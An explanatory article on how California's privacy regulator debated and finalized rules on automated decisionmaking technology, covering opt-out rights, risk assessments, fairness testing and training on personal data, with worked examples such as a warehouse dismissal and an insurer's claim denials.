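Le was more flexible about profiling in public places. Mactaggart complained that the December wording would cover someone who stood in the street and used Yelp to find a Chinese restaurant. He preferred the GDPR's approach, which concerns large-scale, systematic monitoring of public areas. Le replied that he might like to add the word "systematic". Shaikh said staff had meant to cover technologies such as facial recognition and license plate readers, not ordinary apps. The March draft adopted the idea, and its examples of observation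 included Wi-Fi and location trackers. The change was not Le's alone, since Mactaggart had raised the point first.

Behavioral advertising means choosing ads for people based on their past activity. The subcommittee of Le and de la Torre had recommended this threshold, and Mactaggart enthusiastically supported it. The CCPA already lets people opt out when a business shares their data for advertising based on their activity across different companies' sites. The draft also covered ads based on what someone did on a single company's own sites and apps. A shoe store that profiled a customer based on her browsing on its site would have had to let her opt out of that profiling, without exception.

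Business groups wanted a much shorter list. In comments on the formal draft, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the opt-out should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement. The final rules come close to that. In its replies to public comments, the Agency (CPPA) tied all three rights to the use of ADMT for significant decisions. People keep the older right to opt out of ads based on their activity across companies, but they did not gain a new one for ads based on their activity on a company's own sites.

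The final list is narrower than the one Mactaggart supported in December 2023. He objected to the workplace threshold and wanted tighter wording elsewhere, but he favored including behavioral advertising and large-scale surveillance in public.

### A dismissal in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse records how many items each worker scans per hour and averages the figure over 20 shifts. Its software recommends dismissing anyone whose average is below 80. One worker scans 90 items an hour on 17 shifts, but on the other three a faulty scanner records only 20 an hour. Her average is 79.5, and her manager dismisses her.

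Under the March draft, the software is ADMT if the score was a key factor in the manager's decision. The employer should have told the worker in advance that it would use scan rates to decide whom to dismiss, and how it would calculate them. The security exception would not apply, because the employer was measuring productivity. If it had evaluated the software and added safeguards, it could refuse an opt-out from the scoring itself. But staff did not list dismissal among the decisions for which an evaluation was enough, so to use the score for dismissals, the employer would have to honor opt-outs or offer a human appeal. It would probably choose the appeal, since workers who expected low scores would have good reason to opt out.

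After the dismissal, she would receive the second notice and could request access. The response would include her score of 79.5 and how the software calculated it. She would want this before appealing, because she might not otherwise know that the three shifts affected by the scanner had led to her dismissal. She could then tell the reviewer about the scanner. Without those shifts her average is 90, and the reviewer would have the authority to reverse the dismissal.

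The final rules lead to a similar result if the manager simply approves the software's recommendations. The software is then ADMT, and dismissal is a significant decision, so from January 1, 2027, the employer must give the worker a pre-use notice, offer an opt-out or a human appeal, and answer an access request. The exception for hiring does not cover dismissal.

If the manager understands the score, reviews the worker's file and has the authority to keep her, the software is no longer ADMT, and the worker has no right under these rules to a notice, an explanation or an appeal. Even a careful manager may have missed the faulty scanner, because nothing in the file mentioned it. The worker could use the CCPA's general rights to see and correct her data, but she would first have to suspect that it was wrong.

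## Deciding what businesses must test and report

Even if the ADMT rules don't require the warehouse to notify its workers, it would probably have to write a risk assessment of its scoring software. The final rules require one when a business systematically observes employees and uses automated processing to infer how well they work, even if a manager makes every decision. This duty applies whether or not a worker suspects a fault. She will probably never see the assessment, because the business keeps it and shows it to regulators on request.

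### What an assessment contains

The December 2023 draft required an assessment when a business sold or shared personal information, processed sensitive information, used ADMT in one of the listed ways, or trained certain systems on personal information. The transcript of the California Privacy Protection Agency shows that the business had to explain, among other things:

- why it used ADMT instead of processing the information manually
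- how it used the output, for example to set an employee's pay
- what it gained, with an estimate of the profit if the benefit was money
- how the processing might harm consumers, including through discrimination
- whether it had evaluated the ADMT for validity, reliability and fairness, and whether it had considered other versions.

By March 2024 staff had simplified the testing question. The draft required a business to consider whether it had evaluated its ADMT to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate, and what policies and training it used to keep it that way. The draft also prohibited processing if the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports told the Board that no other state privacy law had such a requirement.

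The final rules still require a written account of the purpose, the data, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. But they no longer contain the draft's direct ban on risky processing, and instead describe restricting or prohibiting it as the goal of an assessment. Le had wanted testing to be the minimum, but the rules list policies and training to ensure that ADMT works and does not unlawfully discriminate as an example of a safeguard that a business may consider.

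### From profit to testing

Le began by defending the question about profit, which Mactaggart had called far afield from the risks of processing. The CCPA requires a business to weigh benefits against risks, and Le said a business could not weigh them without knowing the benefit. Shaikh had just made the same point about companies that sell personal information. Urban added that the public had struggled for decades to understand the trade-offs in cost-benefit analyses. Mactaggart accepted this part of the argument and told Le it was "well said."

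Stating the profit makes the comparison more honest, but it may not protect consumers. Because the business receives the money and other people bear the risk, a very profitable use of data could seem easier to justify than a less profitable one with the same risks. Le's argument supports disclosing the profit but leaves open how much weight it should carry.

Stating the profit makes the comparison more honest, but it may not protect consumers. The business receives the money and other people bear the risk, so a very profitable use of data could seem easier to justify than a less profitable one with the same risks. Le's argument supports disclosing the profit but leaves open how much weight the profit should carry.

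His last step concerned systems that control access to jobs or health care. A business that relies on one must know whether it is valid, reliable and fair. In hiring, a reliable tool gives the same application the same score each time, but it is useless unless it is also valid, meaning that the scores measure what the employer wants to know, such as how well someone will do the job.

Mactaggart worried that businesses would have to state their own definitions of equality and discrimination. Le replied that the draft did not impose any one definition of validity, reliability or fairness. Leaving the definitions open answers the complaint that the state would dictate a theory of fairness, but it also lets a business choose the measure that suits it.

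Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women have the required license. A tool that selects exactly the licensed applicants makes no mistakes, but it selects women at half the rate of men. If the tool instead selects 45 from each group, the selection rates are equal, but it rejects 15 licensed men and accepts 15 unlicensed women. A business could call either result fair depending on the definition, so a regulator would need to know which definition it used and why.

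Le also defended the question about other versions of a system. He linked it to disparate impact analysis, which examines whether a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. He conceded that the question might be burdensome and said he would consider other proposals, but he did not concede this about checking whether a system works.

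### The NIST framework

Le called the three tests a "small, tiny subset" of what the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, had said everyone deploying such systems should do. He was right about the size. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
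- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

The draft's three tests correspond to the first and last of these. NIST also treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, which supports Le's insistence on them.

He overstated the framework's force, however, because NIST wrote it for voluntary use. It shows that experts consider these tests good practice, but the Agency still needed its own legal basis to require them.

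### The algorithm that was wrong "90% of the time"

To show why testing mattered, Le cited a current case in which a Medicaid algorithm had allegedly denied claims wrongly 90% of the time. He probably meant *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota less than four weeks earlier. That case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover mostly older people, rather than Medicaid, which is public health insurance for people with low incomes. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for care after a hospital stay.

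The 90% in that complaint is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and nine win. The reversal rate is 90%, but nobody has reviewed the other 990 denials. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.9%, if those 990 were all correct, to 99.9%, if they were all wrong. Patients with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal, so the ten appeals are a poor guide to the rest.

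Even a full count of wrong denials would not give the tool's overall error rate, which also depends on how many claims it handled correctly and how many it wrongly approved. If the insurer had wrongly denied nine claims and correctly approved 9,000, the error rate would be about 0.1%.

Le's figure was therefore misleading, but the example still supports testing. An insurer that looks only at appeals can't tell whether its denials are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. To find out, it would have to review a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

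UnitedHealth has said it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The judge did not decide whether the 90% figure was accurate.

The Agency might also be unable to regulate the system in Le's example, though the example does show the danger of leaving a system untested. In March 2024 Anderson explained that the draft did not cover decisions made with information that the statute exempts, including information subject to California's medical confidentiality law. Many of an insurer's claims records could fall under that exemption or a similar one.

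### Businesses that buy their software

Mactaggart thought the questions made little sense for a company that had bought an ordinary product. He imagined the Agency asking, "why did you buy this accounting software and not another one?" He also called the list of possible harms "mountainous." It included effects on political participation and religious activity, which he did not think businesses should have to assess in a privacy document.

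De la Torre shared some of his concern. Every business under the CCPA that met a trigger would have to write an assessment, including some without a lawyer on staff. But she thought privacy professionals knew how to identify these kinds of harms, and she suggested streamlining the requirements. Shaikh said staff had drawn on the risks that Colorado and other states had identified.

Le again relied on the CCPA's size limits and the focus on critical decisions, but selling data or profiling people could also trigger an assessment.

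Shaikh's answer was more practical for buyers, because service providers and companies that trained a model for others to use would have to help with the assessment. The March draft also let a buyer rely on the seller's evaluation in some cases, after reviewing it. In staff's example, the developer of a facial recognition system finds that the system needs high-quality enrollment photographs to avoid false matches. The buyer must read that finding and take suitable precautions. This is reasonable, since the buyer controls the photographs even if it knows nothing about how the model works.

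### European assessments

Mactaggart also asked why California needed its own document. The GDPR had required data protection impact assessments for five years, and he wanted to know how well they worked. He suggested that if they had no serious flaw, California could accept them and list anything extra it needed. He thought a single global standard would spread further because it would be easier for businesses.

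Le replied that a company with a European assessment was already "very close" to finishing a California one. He said California went further where necessary. He also said one flaw of the European model was that the public saw few of the results. California's draft would improve on this because businesses would disclose at least an abridged version of their assessments.

That advantage was smaller than he suggested, because the December draft required businesses to send the abridged version to the Agency but let them choose whether to link to a public copy of the full assessment. In March, Caroline Kraczon of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, pointed out that the public was guaranteed access only if a company chose to post its assessment. She wanted the Agency to publish the abridged versions in a central collection.

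Ashkan Soltani, the Agency's executive director, offered better evidence against copying Europe. A regulator who received many of these assessments had told him that they rarely contained what was needed, so the regulator almost always had to ask for more. De la Torre, who had written and reviewed European assessments, said they often ran to 40 or 80 pages. She disagreed with Soltani's conclusion, arguing that the Agency could be flexible about the original document because it could always ask for more. She also noted that European assessments would not cover employees based in California.

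The final rules partly match Mactaggart's proposal. A business can reuse an assessment it wrote for another law if the assessment meets California's requirements, or if the business adds whatever is missing.

### Deadlines and what reaches the Agency

Le unsuccessfully proposed shortening the first deadline from 24 months to 12. The final rules give businesses until December 31, 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the rules took effect on January 1, 2026. His deadline would have expired at the end of this month.

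Le was more lenient about later submissions. He liked the staff's proposal for annual submissions but suggested that businesses need not resend an assessment if nothing had changed. He called this "very early thinking." Mactaggart and Worthe agreed, and staff adopted his suggestion in March, although businesses still had to certify each year that they had complied.

The March draft also shortened the abridged version to cover only what had triggered the assessment, the purpose of the processing and the categories of personal information. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, Le said "outside parties" needed to look at these documents. He asked for the abridged version to also list the business's safeguards, so that people would know a company had tested its system and the company could "brag about" it. All the other members accepted the addition, and staff asked only for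 an exception for details that might weaken security or fraud prevention.

Business groups wanted to limit what businesses must send the Agency. Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce said the Agency should receive assessments only when they were relevant to an investigation. Daylami also said the draft did not protect trade secrets from public disclosure, and Peter Leroe-Munoz of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group raised the same concern about public records requests.

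The final submission is closer to what they wanted. A business reports how many assessments it conducted and which categories of personal information they covered, and an executive attests that the business completed them. The submission omits Le's addition, so the business does not have to list its safeguards. The Agency or the Attorney General can still demand the full assessments at any time.

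### Training on personal information

A business may also use personal information to build a system before using that system to make any decisions. An earlier draft required a risk assessment for training any ADMT or artificial intelligence on personal data. By December 2023 the subcommittee had limited this requirement to certain systems, including generative models such as large language models and systems used for important decisions, biometric identification, emotion detection or deepfakes. Worthe asked whether such a specific list would still make sense in five or ten years. De la Torre said the Agency could amend it within a year or two.

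The March draft required a business to write a risk assessment if it trained ADMT or artificial intelligence "capable of" a listed use. Separately, a business that trained ADMT capable of certain uses had to notify the people whose information it wanted to use and let them opt out, without exception.

The word "capable" made both duties broad, because a general-purpose language model can rank job applicants even if its developer built it to draft emails. Daylami objected that the draft covered uses that a business was not considering.

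De la Torre raised the opt-out in March because she saw a clear difference between "thinking with data and acting with data." She feared that developers without enough data would build biased systems. She also asked whether the draft conflicted with Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on generative AI. Le, who had worked with the governor's office on carrying it out, said the order mainly concerned state agencies, so there was no direct conflict. But he thought it was fair to ask whether the rules would harm innovation.

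Le had supported including training in the ADMT rules but was "not wedded to it," and he wanted public comment on the effects of an opt-out. He said people might want to keep their information out of a generative system for reasons of dignity, and that such systems had leaked text from their training data. Removing one person would hardly change a large dataset, he said, but it might matter a lot to that person. If millions opted out, especially from one demographic group, the model might become less accurate.

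Business speakers made that last point more strongly. Abelon of the California Asian Chamber of Commerce called training low-risk as long as the state regulated how businesses used the system. He said opt-outs would make models worse and more biased, especially for small firms with little data. Daylami added that developers don't usually identify individuals during training, so they would have to process more personal information to honor an opt-out.

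Whether opt-outs cause bias depends on who opts out. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people in a dataset belong to a minority group. If 10% of each group opts out, the minority's share remains 10%. If 40% of the minority and 5% of the others opt out, 600 minority members and 8,550 others remain, and the minority's share falls to about 6.6%. A developer could give the remaining minority records more weight, but would still have fewer minority examples to train on.

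The claim that models use data only generically is weaker, because a system that can reproduce text from its training data has retained more than a general pattern. Karla Ortiz, an artist who was suing an image generator company, told the Board that training datasets included nearly all her work and pictures of her face without her consent. A rule about how a model is later used would not have let her refuse.

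The final rules dropped the right to opt out of training but kept the duty to assess its risks. *CPPA rulemaking*, a summary of a later draft by the privacy software company Ketch, still lists training ADMT among six triggers for a risk assessment. Under the final rules, this trigger applies when a business intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train technology that recognizes faces or emotions, verifies identity, or profiles people by their physical or biological traits. The rules no longer list deepfakes or generative models, and a system that is merely capable of a listed use does not trigger an assessment. A business that plans to sell a model for ranking job applicants must therefore assess the risks of training it, but the people whose records are used have no right under the ADMT rules to opt out.
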